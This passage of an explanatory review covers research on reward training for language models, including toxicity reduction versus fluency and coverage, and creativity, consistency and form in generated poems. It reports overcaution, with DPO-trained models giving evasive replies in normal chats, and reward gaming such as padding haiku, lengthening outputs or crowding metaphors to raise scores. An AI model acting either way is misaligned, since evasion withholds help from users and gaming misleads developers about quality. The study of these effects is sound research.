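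Researchers would save each generator at several distances from the reference model and have people compare the texts without knowing which run produced them. The generators should write these texts without a sampling penalty, so that readers judge what the generators have learned. About 200 independent comparisons would usually be enough to detect a 60% preference for one version, while detecting a 55% preference would take about 780.

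To test the conflict with the KL penalty, the runs should use PPO with the simple log-ratio in the reward, and record both that estimate and the KL computed over the whole vocabulary at every position, which cannot be negative. If the derivation holds in real training, the estimate should be negative in runs with a sampling penalty while the full KL rises, and the texts from those runs should become more repetitive once the sampling penalty is off. If repetition does not increase, PPO's token-by-token correction is probably strong enough to cancel the false reward.

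## Does lower toxicity cost coherence, relevance or coverage?

Toxic text is usually a small share of what a generator writes, so removing it should change the overall output very little. If 5% of the output is toxic, removing it takes only 0.05 nats of KL divergence from the original model. Some researchers conclude that a reward that targets toxicity precisely need not make the text worse in other ways. Others point out that detoxified models have produced evasive answers, clumsy sentences and less text about some groups of people.

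Experiments so far have often cut toxicity substantially with only a small loss of fluency, but the last small cuts have reduced fluency much more. Evasiveness and lost coverage are more serious problems, partly because the usual measures barely detect them.

### What the usual measures capture

Most studies prompt a model with the openings of sentences from the web, generate several continuations for each prompt, and score them with Perspective, the classifier that Wu and colleagues used for their sentence rewards. The average maximum toxicity is the highest score among a prompt's continuations, averaged over all prompts. The toxic rate is the share of prompts with at least one continuation that scores above 0.5.

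Both figures rise with the number of continuations. If 1% of a model's continuations are toxic, a prompt has a 3% chance of getting at least one toxic continuation in three attempts and a 22% chance in 25. Published studies use anything from 3 to 25, so their toxicity figures are not comparable. The classifier also makes mistakes. *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026) reports 88% agreement between the 0.5 threshold and human raters. A toxic rate below 1% therefore means that few texts cross Perspective's threshold, but readers may still object to some of the texts that don't.

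The usual measure of fluency is perplexity, which Wu and colleagues also used. A larger model's probabilities for the $N$ tokens of a text give

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\Big(-\frac1N\sum_{t=1}^{N}\ln p(y_t\mid y_{<t})\Big)$$

A perplexity of 11 means that, on average, the larger model was as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 11 equally likely ones. Predictable text gets a low perplexity, so the repeated line about the winter sea would score very well and a fresh image would score badly.

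Distinct-2 resembles Kim and Seo's repetition term, but it divides the number of distinct word pairs by the length of the text. A list of random words would score close to the maximum. None of these metrics measures whether a continuation suits its prompt or which people and subjects the model still writes about, so most comparisons leave out relevance and coverage.

### The rising price of steering harder

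Deng and Raffel (2023), in *Reward-Augmented Decoding*, compared many methods on GPT-2 Large, using 10,000 non-toxic prompts and 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each. Their own method steers the model during generation without changing its parameters. At each step, a small reward model predicts how non-toxic the text would be with each of the $k$ most probable tokens added. The method then multiplies each token's probability by $e^{s\rho}$, where $\rho$ is the prediction for that token, between 0 and 1, and $s$ is the strength of the steering.

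The best possible generator under a KL penalty has the same form, with $1/\beta$ in place of $s$, but applies the factor to whole texts. Raising $s$ therefore resembles lowering $\beta$ or putting more weight on toxicity. The steering results in the table use $k = 20$. Quark fine-tunes a model on text labelled for toxicity.

| Method | Average maximum toxicity | Toxic rate | Perplexity | Distinct-2 |
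|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.384 | 25.7% | 11.31 | 0.85 |
| Further training on non-toxic text | 0.270 | 9.3% | 31.21 | 0.84 |
| PPO | 0.218 | 4.4% | 14.27 | 0.80 |
| Quark | 0.196 | 3.5% | 12.47 | 0.80 |
| Steering, strength 10 | 0.265 | 7.6% | 12.54 | 0.81 |
| Steering, strength 50 | 0.183 | 1.4% | 13.06 | 0.81 |
| Steering, strength 100 | 0.148 | 0.5% | 13.70 | 0.81 |
| Steering, strength 200 | 0.114 | 0.2% | 15.93 | 0.79 |
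| Steering, strength 300 | 0.099 | 0.1% | 19.97 | 0.76 |

In the steering rows, perplexity rises slowly at first as toxicity falls, then steeply. Between strengths 10 and 100, each reduction of 0.01 in average maximum toxicity adds about 0.1 to perplexity. Between 100 and 300, it adds about 1.3. By strength 100, only one prompt in 200 still produces a toxic continuation, so steering harder mostly lowers the toxicity scores of texts that Perspective already rates as non-toxic. In a composite reward, the developer could avoid the steep rise in perplexity by capping the non-toxicity score at the level where readers no longer object to the text.

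The curve has the same shape for the newer LLaMA models. Steering the 65-billion-parameter version at strength 100 reduced toxicity from 0.337 to 0.232 and raised perplexity from 10.42 to 12.27. At strength 500, toxicity fell to 0.133, but perplexity reached 28.64 and distinct-2 dropped from 0.80 to 0.70. Without steering, toxicity barely varied with model size, ranging from 0.336 to 0.338 across LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters.

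The PPO result suggests that training changes far more than the toxic texts. The untreated model produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts for 25.7% of prompts. If all prompts were equally risky, about 1.2% of continuations would be toxic. The true share is probably higher because some prompts are riskier than others, but removing a few per cent of texts would hardly affect the average perplexity. PPO raised average perplexity by 26%, so it probably changed a lot of harmless text. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, sentence-level rewards removed most of the loss of fluency, which also suggests that imprecise training causes the loss.

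These comparisons need some caution because Deng and Raffel copied the PPO and Quark figures from an earlier paper that used an older version of Perspective, and both methods had trained on Perspective's scores. Perplexity also depends on how the model samples tokens. At strength 10, raising $k$ from 20 to 50 left toxicity almost unchanged but increased perplexity from 12.54 to 16.86, a larger increase than under PPO. The text also became more varied, with distinct-2 rising from 0.81 to 0.84, so the higher perplexity is not clearly a loss.

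### How a group can disappear from the text

When training for lower toxicity reduces coverage, the cause is usually the classifier. Faal, Schmitt and Yu (2022) explain in *Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-Based Language Models* that toxicity classifiers often wrongly flag text that names a frequently abused group, such as Muslim, Jewish, Black or Asian people. A generator trained on those scores can raise its reward by not mentioning these groups.

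Suppose a classifier gives harmless sentences a toxicity of 0.1, but 0.3 if they mention a particular religion. With a weight of 1 on non-toxicity and a $\beta$ of 0.1, the best possible generator makes those mentions about 7 times rarer relative to other harmless text. At a $\beta$ of 0.05, they become about 55 times rarer. The KL penalty does little to prevent this. If 2% of the reference model's texts mention the religion, dropping all of them requires a divergence of only 0.02 nats, the same as removing equally rare abuse. The average perplexity and distinct-2 would barely change.

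Faal and colleagues summarise two studies from 2021 that found such losses. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues found that detoxification made models worse at handling the language of marginalised communities. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues found that it reduced coverage of marginalised groups and their dialects. Stronger detoxification increased the bias, as the calculation with the two values of $\beta$ would suggest.

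To reduce the false alarms, Faal and colleagues trained a classifier on about 1.8 million online comments to perform six tasks. Besides detecting toxicity and its type, it had to identify any gender, religion, race or sexual orientation that a comment mentioned, which was meant to help it distinguish mentioning a group from attacking it. Of the comments it flagged, 89% were toxic, compared with 83% for a classifier trained on toxicity alone. It also caught 90% of toxic comments, compared with 71% for the other classifier.

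They then used this classifier as the reward for training the smallest GPT-2 model with PPO. To check the effect on different groups, they had the model continue sentences from Wikipedia 20 times each.

| Subject of the prompt | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Toxic rate before | Toxic rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 71.18 | 77.69 | 52.5% | 2.2% |
| Men | 73.49 | 76.22 | 43.4% | 2.0% |
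| European Americans | 83.58 | 83.28 | 37.4% | 1.8% |
| African Americans | 83.44 | 78.23 | 44.7% | 1.8% |
| Asian Americans | 81.39 | 78.72 | 37.5% | 3.4% |
| Latino Americans | 81.12 | 74.17 | 43.0% | 2.0% |
| Religious beliefs | 71.18 | 95.06 | 45.3% | 2.0% |

Toxicity fell sharply for every group, and for most of them perplexity improved or hardly changed. The exception was religion, where perplexity rose by a third. That rise is a warning sign, but it is hard to interpret because the paper gives the same starting value, 71.18, for religion and for women, so one of the two may be a copying error. The paper also combines seven belief groups in one figure, which could hide a much larger effect on one of them.

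The experiment does not show that the improved classifier protected coverage. Faal and colleagues did not train a second generator with the ordinary classifier for comparison, and they did not count how often the continuations stayed on the subject of the prompt. A model that responded to every mention of Islam with a fluent, harmless sentence about something else would score well on both measures in the table.

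They also let the generator move far from the reference model, with a KL target of 18 nats. Even if half of all texts were toxic, removing them would take only 0.7 nats, so most of the 18 nats was available for other changes. When they removed the KL penalty, the generator repeated fragments such as "cour". That output contains no insults, so a reward for non-toxicity alone does not favour better writing over it.

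### Polite replies that avoid the question

In *Adversarial DPO*, Kim and Lee (2024) measured evasiveness directly. They used DPO to train Llama 2 7B on pairs of replies in which a larger Llama 2 chat model had chosen the better one. Under ordinary DPO, toxicity was only one of several factors that could decide that choice.

ADPO adds a separate signal for toxicity. The researchers first trained the model to imitate ordinary conversations and 8,000 others that ended in an unsafe reply and carried a special marker. When they added the marker to a prompt, the model wrote a toxic reply. Training then pushed the model towards the preferred reply and away from both the rejected and the toxic one.

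GPT-4 judged whether each finished reply was coherent, evasive or toxic. One set of test conversations came from users trying to provoke harmful replies, and the other came from users chatting normally.

| Training | Coherent, hostile chats | Evasive, hostile chats | Toxic, hostile chats | Coherent, normal chats | Evasive, normal chats | Toxic, normal chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, no toxic examples | 86.0% | 35.1% | 4.7% | 91.3% | 9.4% | 0.2% |
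| The same, then DPO | 91.5% | 56.0% | 0.1% | 81.5% | 23.7% | 0.0% |
| Imitation, with marked toxic examples | 73.8% | 31.7% | 13.3% | 98.5% | 2.2% | 0.1% |
| The same, then DPO | 89.8% | 41.5% | 0.2% | 87.7% | 10.9% | 0.0% |
| The same, then ADPO | 92.6% | 33.9% | 1.2% | 98.0% | 2.7% | 0.1% |

DPO did the most harm in normal chats, where only 0.2% of replies were toxic beforehand. Coherence there fell by ten percentage points, and evasive replies became more than twice as common. In hostile chats, coherence improved. ADPO kept normal chats almost as coherent and direct as before, but 1.2% of its replies in hostile chats were toxic. That is about 9 of 772 replies, compared with about 2 for DPO from the same starting model.

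In one sample conversation, a user who has lost his job wants help burning down his boss's house. The DPO and ADPO models both give non-toxic replies, but the DPO reply is evasive, saying that it needs to understand the question. The ADPO model responds to what he said, telling him not to resort to violence and suggesting that he talk to a friend or relative.

Kim and Lee attribute the evasiveness to vague preferences. When the reason for a choice is unclear, a noncommittal reply safely avoids a bad result. If they are right, a separate toxicity score should reduce relevance less than a general preference score that combines toxicity with other qualities. The evidence is thin, since they trained each model only once and used different penalty strengths for DPO and ADPO. GPT-4's labels also agreed only moderately with human labels (an F1 score of 0.776, where 1 is perfect agreement).

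### Losses that have nothing to do with toxicity

General preference training may not reduce toxicity. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, trained four models of 1.4 to 7 billion parameters on about 100,000 pairs of replies that annotators had compared for helpfulness and harmlessness. On prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, toxicity rose slightly when the models imitated the preferred replies and fell slightly during PPO or DPO, so the net change was negligible.

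This follows from the training data, in which Perspective rated 5.7% of the preferred replies as toxic, compared with 8.6% of the rejected ones. A model trained to imitate the preferred replies therefore learns some toxic language. In at least 85% of pairs neither reply was toxic, so the choice must have depended on something else. The comparisons therefore correct for toxicity only weakly, and a developer who wants less of it needs a scorer that measures it.

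Other qualities changed much more. The models' accuracy on a test of truthfulness fell by 25% on average, and their agreement with stereotyped statements about demographic groups rose from under 40% to over 80%. Li and colleagues suspect that training for helpfulness made the models more likely to agree with users. A toxicity classifier would probably miss agreement with a stereotype, since the harmful reply can be a simple "yes".

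These losses occurred even though toxicity barely changed. So if a developer adds a toxicity reward to general preference training and the answers become less truthful, the toxicity reward may not be the cause. To find out, the developer has to compare the model with one trained on the same preferences without the toxicity reward, not just with the model before training.

### Why rare toxic text survives training

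Reinforcement learning becomes less effective at reducing toxicity as toxic text becomes rarer. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* that training directly lowers the probability of a bad text only when the generator writes it. If one text in 1,000 is toxic and GRPO compares eight at a time, fewer than 1% of groups contain a toxic text. Raising the weight on toxicity makes the updates from those groups larger but not more frequent.

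RePULSe trains a second model to find bad texts that the generator might still write, then directly lowers the probability of those texts. In a small test, a compact version of GPT-2 completed the phrase "This man is a" with up to two tokens, so the researchers could calculate the exact probability of a swear word. Under ordinary training, that probability fell quickly and then almost levelled off, while with RePULSe it kept falling and ended much lower. RePULSe achieved this with nearly the same average reward as the other methods.

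That test had no KL penalty. With a penalty, some loss is unavoidable, because the best possible generator, $\pi^*$, still gives every text that the reference model can write some probability. Writing $J$ for the average reward after the penalty, the derivation of that generator gives

$$J(\pi)=\beta\ln Z-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

If a share $q$ of the texts $\pi^*$ writes are bad, a generator that never writes them but otherwise behaves the same has a KL divergence of $-\ln(1-q)$ from $\pi^*$ and loses $-\beta\ln(1-q)$ in penalised reward. With $q$ at 1% and $\beta$ at 0.2, the loss is 0.002 points. The KL penalty therefore forces a trade-off, but a tiny one if training removes only the bad texts. A much larger loss means training has also changed other texts or has not come close to the best solution.

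Zhao and colleagues also trained two small chat models, with 135 million and one billion parameters, using penalty coefficients of 0.2 and 2. They counted an output as bad if a general reward model gave it a very low score, so these results do not measure toxicity specifically. Methods that made bad outputs rarer tended to lower the average penalised reward, but RePULSe balanced the two better than the alternatives, even with half as many updates to the generator. At the smaller size, this advantage appeared only when bad outputs were already rare. The researchers also warn that RePULSe's second model, which learns to write bad text, could do harm if it leaked.

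### Leaving acceptable text alone

Saglam and Kalogerias reduce toxicity without training. Their method makes small random changes to the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model, has the model write a continuation for each version and scores each continuation for toxicity. It uses the scores to estimate which direction lowers toxicity, moves the prompt's representation that way and repeats. The method stops once the continuation scores below 0.5, so it does not alter text that already passes.

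The test used 1,199 provocative prompts, with three continuations each. For GPT-2 Large, the toxic rate fell from 63.9% to 0.3%, and perplexity rose from 4.13 to 5.53. Deng and Raffel's steering at strength 75 reached almost the same average maximum toxicity, but with a perplexity of 6.25 and a toxic rate of 6.6%. This fits the idea that enforcing a minimum standard raises perplexity less than pushing every text towards lower toxicity. Some increase was likely anyway, since these prompts often make an insult the most predictable continuation.

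The new method had an advantage because it used Perspective's scores while generating text, and Perspective also scored the results. It still did better at similar perplexity when a different classifier, Detoxify, scored them. However, it takes up to nine seconds per prompt, compared with about one for steering.

Saglam and Kalogerias obtained similar results with newer models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 2 families, so the small loss of fluency is not limited to GPT-2. But all of these were pre-trained models without safety training. Current chat models have had such training, so a further toxicity reward would have less toxicity to remove and might mainly add refusals, as happened in Lee and colleagues' hunting example when harmlessness was given full weight.

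### Telling the causes of a loss apart

When lower toxicity makes the writing worse, the toxicity classifier may be wrong, the weight on toxicity may be too high, or the prompt may call for something offensive. Suppose a user asks for a story in which a prison guard torments an inmate. One version gives the guard a vicious speech and scores 0.9 for consistency with the prompt and 0.4 for non-toxicity. A softened version scores 0.5 and 0.9. If consistency has a weight of 1, the softened version has the higher weighted total once the weight on non-toxicity exceeds 0.8.

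If readers who see the speech in context would rate it 0.7 for non-toxicity, the softened version should win only when the weight is above 2. At a weight of 1, it therefore wins only because of the classifier's error, which spoils the story. At a weight of 3, it would win even with a perfect classifier, so the weight is justified only if readers care that much about offence. If readers agree with the original score of 0.4, they have to choose between a convincing guard and an inoffensive story.

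Each explanation predicts a different result when the developer changes the training or consults readers:

| Possible cause | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier errors | Have readers rate the penalised texts in context, then retrain on the corrected scores with the same weight | Readers find many of the texts harmless, and the lost quality returns |
| Too much weight on toxicity | Keep the classifier and train at several weights | Quality returns at a lower weight, and readers find no more toxic text |
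| A real conflict | Ask readers separately how well each text meets its prompt and how offensive it is | The texts that meet the prompt best are also the most offensive |

The developer can check for classifier errors with less work by taking harmless sentences, replacing the name of one religion or ethnic group with another, and seeing whether the toxicity score changes. To detect lost coverage, the developer also has to count how often the generator mentions each group before and after training, using prompts that leave the subject open. Detecting a fall from 2% of texts to 1% would take about 2,300 texts from each version.

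Toxicity seems to be weighted too heavily at the steep end of Deng and Raffel's curve, since weaker steering restores most of the fluency and lets through very little toxic text. The fall in coverage that Welbl and colleagues reported more likely comes from classifier errors, since mentioning a group is not offensive in itself.

None of these experiments tests whether lowering toxicity conflicts with writing good fiction, because their prompts are mostly web sentences, encyclopaedia sentences and conversations. A fair test would use two sets of story prompts, one that needs a cruel character and one that does not, and train the same generator with and without the toxicity reward. If readers find that the reward makes stories worse in both sets, this conflict cannot be the whole explanation. If only the stories with cruel characters get worse, and readers also find the better versions written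 without the reward offensive, the developer has to decide how much cruelty to allow when a user asks for it.

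## Do creativity, consistency and form pull against each other?

A surprising image can confuse a reader, and a strict form rules out many of the words a poet might want. Some researchers therefore expect any training that makes text coherent and well formed to make it less original. Others argue that generators lose originality only because training doesn't reward it, so rewarding originality could restore it without making the text worse in other ways.

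The second view explains most of the measured conflict between good writing and correct form. There is less evidence on originality, because few researchers have asked readers to judge it separately from how much they like a text.

### One surprising poem or many different ones

The originality of individual poems doesn't guarantee variety across a set, or vice versa. A reward given to each text separately can encourage surprise, but it cannot measure variety across the set.

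The formulas show why. If a generator writes text $y$ with probability $\pi(y)$ and the text earns $r(y)$, the average reward is

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)$$

Suppose 100 poems each score 0.8. A generator that writes all of them equally often averages 0.8, and so does one that writes only the first. Variety depends on pairs of texts. With $d(y,y')$ for the distance between two texts, it can be measured as

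$$\sum_{y}\sum_{y'}\pi(y)\,\pi(y')\,d(y,y')$$

If any two different poems are at a distance of 1, the first generator scores 0.99 for variety and the second scores 0.

The KL penalty depends on the whole range of texts, and if all 100 poems scored the same, it would preserve the reference model's mixture. But small differences in score can change that mixture greatly. If one poem scores 0.9, the others score 0.8 and $\beta$ is 0.02, the optimal generator multiplies the first poem's odds by $e^5$, or about 148, and writes it 60% of the time.

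Albalak and colleagues measure originality by comparing a text with ordinary responses, which captures surprise but not variety. For comparison with their main method, they also trained a generator with GRPO on a reward that multiplies each text's quality by its diversity within the group. The diversity term falls when the generator repeats itself. An optional third multiplier, the text's distance from a frozen model's responses, falls when the generator writes what that model would have written.

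In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026) measured the variety among 16 responses to each prompt by averaging three scores, based on how far apart the responses' embeddings were, how rarely one response implied another, and how many different word sequences the responses contained. PPO, DPO and two related methods, all applied to the old LLaMA-7B model, had similar averages. The choice of training algorithm may therefore matter less for variety than what the reward measures, although the prompts were general instructions, not requests for poems.

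### Original poems that readers do not prefer

West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, compared the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model, which has had only pre-training, with versions trained further to follow instructions and match human preferences. West and Potts asked three models for four-line poems about coffee, sleep, weather and smartphones, and took five poems per topic from each model.

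Each topic had separate contests for originality, pleasantness and overall preference. Each of the 12 contests had 15 poems and 60 comparisons between random pairs, for a total of 720 comparisons. A variant of the Bradley–Terry model turned the comparisons into rankings. The table shows which model wrote the top poem in each contest.

| Model | Originality contests won | Pleasantness contests won | Preference contests won |
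|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Llama-Instruct | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Tulu-Full | 0 | 2 | 2 |

If all the poems had been equally original, the base model would have had about a 1 in 81 chance of winning all four originality contests. But readers generally did not like its poems, which had a median preference rank of 10.5 out of 15. Across all the poems, preference had an average rank correlation of 0.34 with pleasantness and −0.08 with originality. With so few poems, −0.08 is indistinguishable from zero.

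These readers therefore seem to have been roughly indifferent to originality rather than opposed to it. A reward model trained on their choices would reward pleasantness and give almost no weight to originality. This fits the view that current rewards are at fault, but it does not show that a different reward would produce poems both original and coherent.

The contests also identify only the best poem in each set, not the typical one, and nobody rated coherence. West and Potts kept generating poems until they had enough with four lines, so the contests do not show how often each model got the form wrong.

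Their other tests suggest that the models lose most of their unpredictability before reinforcement learning begins. In a game of hide-and-seek, the model chose a hiding place and an opponent who knew its probabilities searched the most likely one. For a perfectly random hider, the win rate minus the loss rate would be 71.4 percentage points. It was 51.0 for the 70-billion-parameter base model, 6.2 for the Tulu version trained only by imitation, −30.2 for the DPO version and −33.6 for the full version, which also had reinforcement learning. Choosing hiding places is different from writing poems, but a developer who starts from a model with this kind of training may already have lost much of the variety, and a KL penalty would then keep the generator close to a predictable reference model.

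### A million poems with the same words

Matthews and Hamilton (2026), in *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, looked for repetition across a much larger collection. They combined 15 poetic forms with 248 topics and had 19 models each write a request for all 3,720 combinations, so that the results would not depend on one wording. Sixteen open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, all trained to follow instructions, then answered every request, producing 1,130,888 poems.

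The researchers measured the similarity of two poems by dividing the number of content words they shared by the number of distinct content words across the two. When the same model wrote poems in the same form on the same topic, haiku were the most alike, averaging 0.159, and couplets the least, averaging 0.082. Two poems with ten distinct content words each would share about 2.7 words at the haiku average and 1.5 at the couplet average. In one example, models from different families began a haiku about incarceration with "Cold stone walls confine" and "Cold steel walls confine".

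Strict form may reduce variety, but the haiku result has other possible explanations. A haiku is so short that a few words suggested by its topic make up much of the poem. The tradition also favours certain images, which the models have presumably learned. Matthews and Hamilton did not separate these effects or check whether the poems followed their forms.

Their other counts show how often the models repeat certain words and phrases. Every model used "light" in more than 40% of its poems. The Gemma 3 models used "plea" in 26% to 53% of theirs, while no other model used it in more than 2%. The Ministral models began 16.8% of their poems with "in twilight's hush".

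Each model rhymed at least 3,794 different words, counting only rhymes at most two lines apart, but repeated a small share of rhyming pairs very often. The most common 1% of pairs accounted for 30.7% to 49.8% of all uses, depending on the model, compared with 11.9% in a collection of 1,442 published human poems. This comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because each model wrote about 70,000 poems. A larger collection contains more rare pairs, so its top 1% includes more pairs and can cover a larger share of the total.

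Matthews and Hamilton conclude that the models can write varied poems but rarely do. The large stock of rhymes supports this. It also suggests that a suitable reward could make rare rhymes more common, since reinforcement learning can reinforce a rhyme only if the generator sometimes uses it. But the study included no base models and did not rate the poems' quality, so it cannot show whether training caused the repetition or whether the rarer words made better poems.

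### Making a broken rule impossible to outweigh

Form is easier to study because a checker can test whether a text follows the rules. Liao and colleagues trained generators with both their scorers, the writing-quality model and the checklist verifier. Their method, RLMR, changes the rewards inside GRPO so that a high writing-quality score cannot make up for a broken rule.

First, the generator writes $n$ texts for a prompt and the writing model scores each one. The verifier then marks the $k$ texts that break a rule, and the method subtracts the same penalty, $\delta$, from all of them. The penalty has to be large enough to put even the best-written offender at least $\gamma$ points below the group's new average:

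$$r_{\max}-\delta\ \le\ \frac{1}{n}\Big(\sum_i r_i-k\,\delta\Big)-\gamma$$

Here $r_{\max}$ is the highest writing score among the texts that break a rule. The penalty appears on both sides because subtracting it also lowers the average. Solving for it gives

$$\delta\ \ge\ \frac{n\,(r_{\max}+\gamma)-\sum_i r_i}{n-k}$$

Suppose three texts score 8, 7 and 4 for writing, only the first breaks a rule, and $\gamma$ is 1. The penalty is $(27-19)/2$, or 4, so the rewards become 4, 7 and 4. Without the penalty, the advantages would have been about +1.0, +0.4 and −1.4, and training would have favoured the text that broke the rule. With the penalty, they are about −0.7, +1.4 and −0.7. If the first text had scored 10 for writing, the penalty would have been 6 and the final rewards the same, so a higher writing score cannot make up for breaking the rule.

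A text can follow the rules and still become less likely, as the third one did. The method also discards a group if every text in it breaks a rule or if all the scores are very high or very low, because such groups offer too little contrast to learn from. A generator that never produces a valid sestina would therefore learn nothing from requests for one.

Liao and colleagues trained on 8,739 writing requests. The table below shows the results for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The first two columns measure writing, and the last two measure how well the model follows instructions.

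| Reward | WritingBench score | Wins against reference texts, WriteEval | ComplexBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 6.14 | 3.9% | 74.8% | 83.4% |
| Writing quality only | 7.05 | 8.0% | 68.4% | 80.4% |
| Rule checks only | 5.73 | 1.2% | 83.9% | 82.8% |
| Average of both | 7.13 | 6.4% | 73.9% | 84.0% |
| RLMR | 7.93 | 11.6% | 79.0% | 86.7% |

Training on writing quality alone made the model worse at following instructions, and training on rules alone made its writing worse. RLMR improved both compared with the original model, so most of the apparent conflict between good writing and correct form came from the rewards. Some conflict remained, since training on rules alone still gave the best result on ComplexBench.

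Length explains part of the conflict. When the generator was trained on the writing reward alone, its average output grew to more than 1,400 tokens, which makes word limits hard to meet. The writing reward kept rising while performance on IFEval fell, which would happen if the generator had learned that longer texts score higher.

The human evaluation is less convincing. On 200 requests, evaluators preferred RLMR to the writing-only version in 45.5% of comparisons and to the version with averaged scores in 33.5%; the rest were ties or losses. The abstract, however, gives a win rate of 72.75%, and the text gives the writing-only model a WritingBench score of 6.35 rather than 7.05. RLMR beat simple averaging on both writing measures for all four models, but with the smallest model it scored slightly lower on ComplexBench. None of these tests measured originality or variety separately.

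*HARPO* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar rule to faithfulness, a form of consistency in which a text makes only claims that its source supports. The generator earns 1 point if a judge finds no unsupported passage, and only then can it earn a further reward for writing. Otherwise it loses points in proportion to the share of the text that is unsupported. Training began with 95% creative-writing requests and gradually moved to 95% factual ones.

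Qwen3-4B's rate of unsupported answers on a question-answering test fell from 3.29% to 1.02%, while its creative-writing score rose from 16.95% to 27.54%, so faithfulness and creative writing can improve together. The method did better than a weighted sum on summaries, but it had a lower creative-writing score and produced slightly more unsupported answers. The researchers ran each experiment once, and the judge that supplied the reward also counted the unsupported answers. Writing a faithful summary also differs from writing a consistent poem, which has no source to check against.

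### How well creativity scorers agree with people

Conditional rewards still rely on a scorer for the writing. Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Creativity*, built a story scorer that writes an analysis before choosing between two continuations. It considers originality and emotional effect, as well as coherence, the plot outline and whether characters behave consistently.

Professional screenwriters had compared more than 4,000 pairs of stories. Gemini-2.5-Pro wrote explanations for these choices, and the researchers kept about 1,400 in which its verdict matched the screenwriters' regardless of which story it was shown first. The scorer first learned to imitate those explanations. It was then trained by reinforcement learning on the remaining pairs and on other pairs where several language models agreed, with a reward whenever its verdict matched the label.

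On 500 new pairs, the best version matched screenwriters' choices 68.3% of the time, compared with 62.0% for Claude-4-Sonnet and 60.0% for Gemini-2.5-Pro. An ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model of the same size matched them 54.1% of the time, barely better than guessing. Human readers preferred stories from a 72-billion-parameter generator trained with the new scorer in 59.1% of comparisons with Gemini-2.5-Pro, and preferred Gemini's in 25.4%.

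This is better evidence than most creative-writing studies offer, because people judged the finished stories. It shows that one reward covering both creativity and consistency can improve stories overall. But each verdict combines the criteria, so the 68.3% does not measure how well the scorer detects originality. Scores based only on coherence might match the screenwriters' verdicts almost as often.

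In *Training Emergent Joint Associations* (2025), Singh, Singha and colleagues tried to measure creativity more directly, as the ability to connect distant ideas. Language-model graders identify associations in a text and score how unusual they are, how many there are, how many subjects they cover and how fully the text develops them. The researchers adjusted the graders using human annotations of 50 samples.

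The reward correlated at 0.78 with people's creativity ratings of a sample of stories, and at between 0.75 and 0.80 for each of three models. If both sets of scores followed bell curves, the reward and the human ratings would rank a random pair of stories the same way about 78% of the time. That is higher than 68.3%, but the two tests used different stories, and Li and colleagues' pairs may have been harder to tell apart.

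After training, scores on a storytelling benchmark rose by 9.8% to 13.4%, according to an automatic evaluator. Fluency occasionally dropped, and one model became slightly worse at writing code. Two of the four measures give higher scores for more associations and more detail, so a generator could raise its scores by crowding a poem with metaphors, even if the measures agreed with people's judgements before training.

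### Rewarding variety directly

Neither of these scorers measures variety. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (Solati Dehkordi and Lampos, 2026) calculates part of the reward from the whole group of outputs. Its method, DivLM, first trains a model on 18 million tokens of fiction, then uses GRPO to encourage differences in genre, style, tone and names.

A language model classifies each story, and the reward is highest when a group divides evenly among the categories. With nine stories and three tones, the ideal is three of each. If eight stories are sombre and one is humorous, each sombre story receives 0.17 for tone and the humorous one receives 0.67. But the formula can reward an overrepresented tone as much as an underrepresented one. If five stories are sombre, three humorous and one neutral, the neutral story receives 0.67, the same as each sombre one, although the group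 lacks neutral stories.

The generator receives the diversity reward only for stories that meet a minimum standard for following the prompt, reaching an ending and avoiding commentary on the task, so a bizarre story that ignores its prompt earns nothing for being different. Stories with serious faults of length or coherence get −1.

Solati Dehkordi and Lampos tested two models with 8 and 9 billion parameters. Diversity was on average more than 9% higher than with other methods, while overall quality and instruction following held up. Diversity also increased on an embedding measure that was not part of the reward, so the generator is less likely to have merely exploited the categories. Some of the gain may have come from the extra training on fiction.

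*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) gives stronger support to the view that the reward is at fault. It combined a reward for quality with one for differences in meaning between outputs. On five benchmarks of instruction following and creative writing, the outputs were better and more novel than those from training on quality alone. If variety always reduced quality, rewarding it should have lowered the quality scores. The improvement may have come from exploration, since a generator that tries more kinds of text has more chances to find good ones.

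### Three scorers and one haiku

Imperfect scorers can create a conflict, as in this invented example. A user asks for a haiku about the winter sea, and the generator writes four. The form checker gives one-third of a point for each line with the expected number of syllables (five, seven and five). The consistency judge gives higher scores to familiar images, and the creativity judge scores obscure writing as if it were original.

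| Haiku | Form | Consistency | Creativity | Sum, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain: Snow on the sea / the ferry's empty chairs / all facing the shore | 0.33 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1.73 |
| Padded: Cold snow on the sea / the ferry's empty, bare chairs / all facing the shore | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 2.30 |
| Familiar: Cold waves meet the shore / grey gulls cry in winter wind / the sea sleeps in snow | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 2.15 |
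| Obscure: Salt algebra hums / the ferry forgets its blue / chairs of frozen noon | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.95 | 2.35 |

Suppose readers like the plain haiku best. It still scores lowest, because its first two lines are each a syllable short. The padded version corrects the syllable count with "cold" and "bare", but these words add no meaning, since snow is always cold and the chairs are already empty. The obscure haiku scores highest when the ratings are weighted equally.

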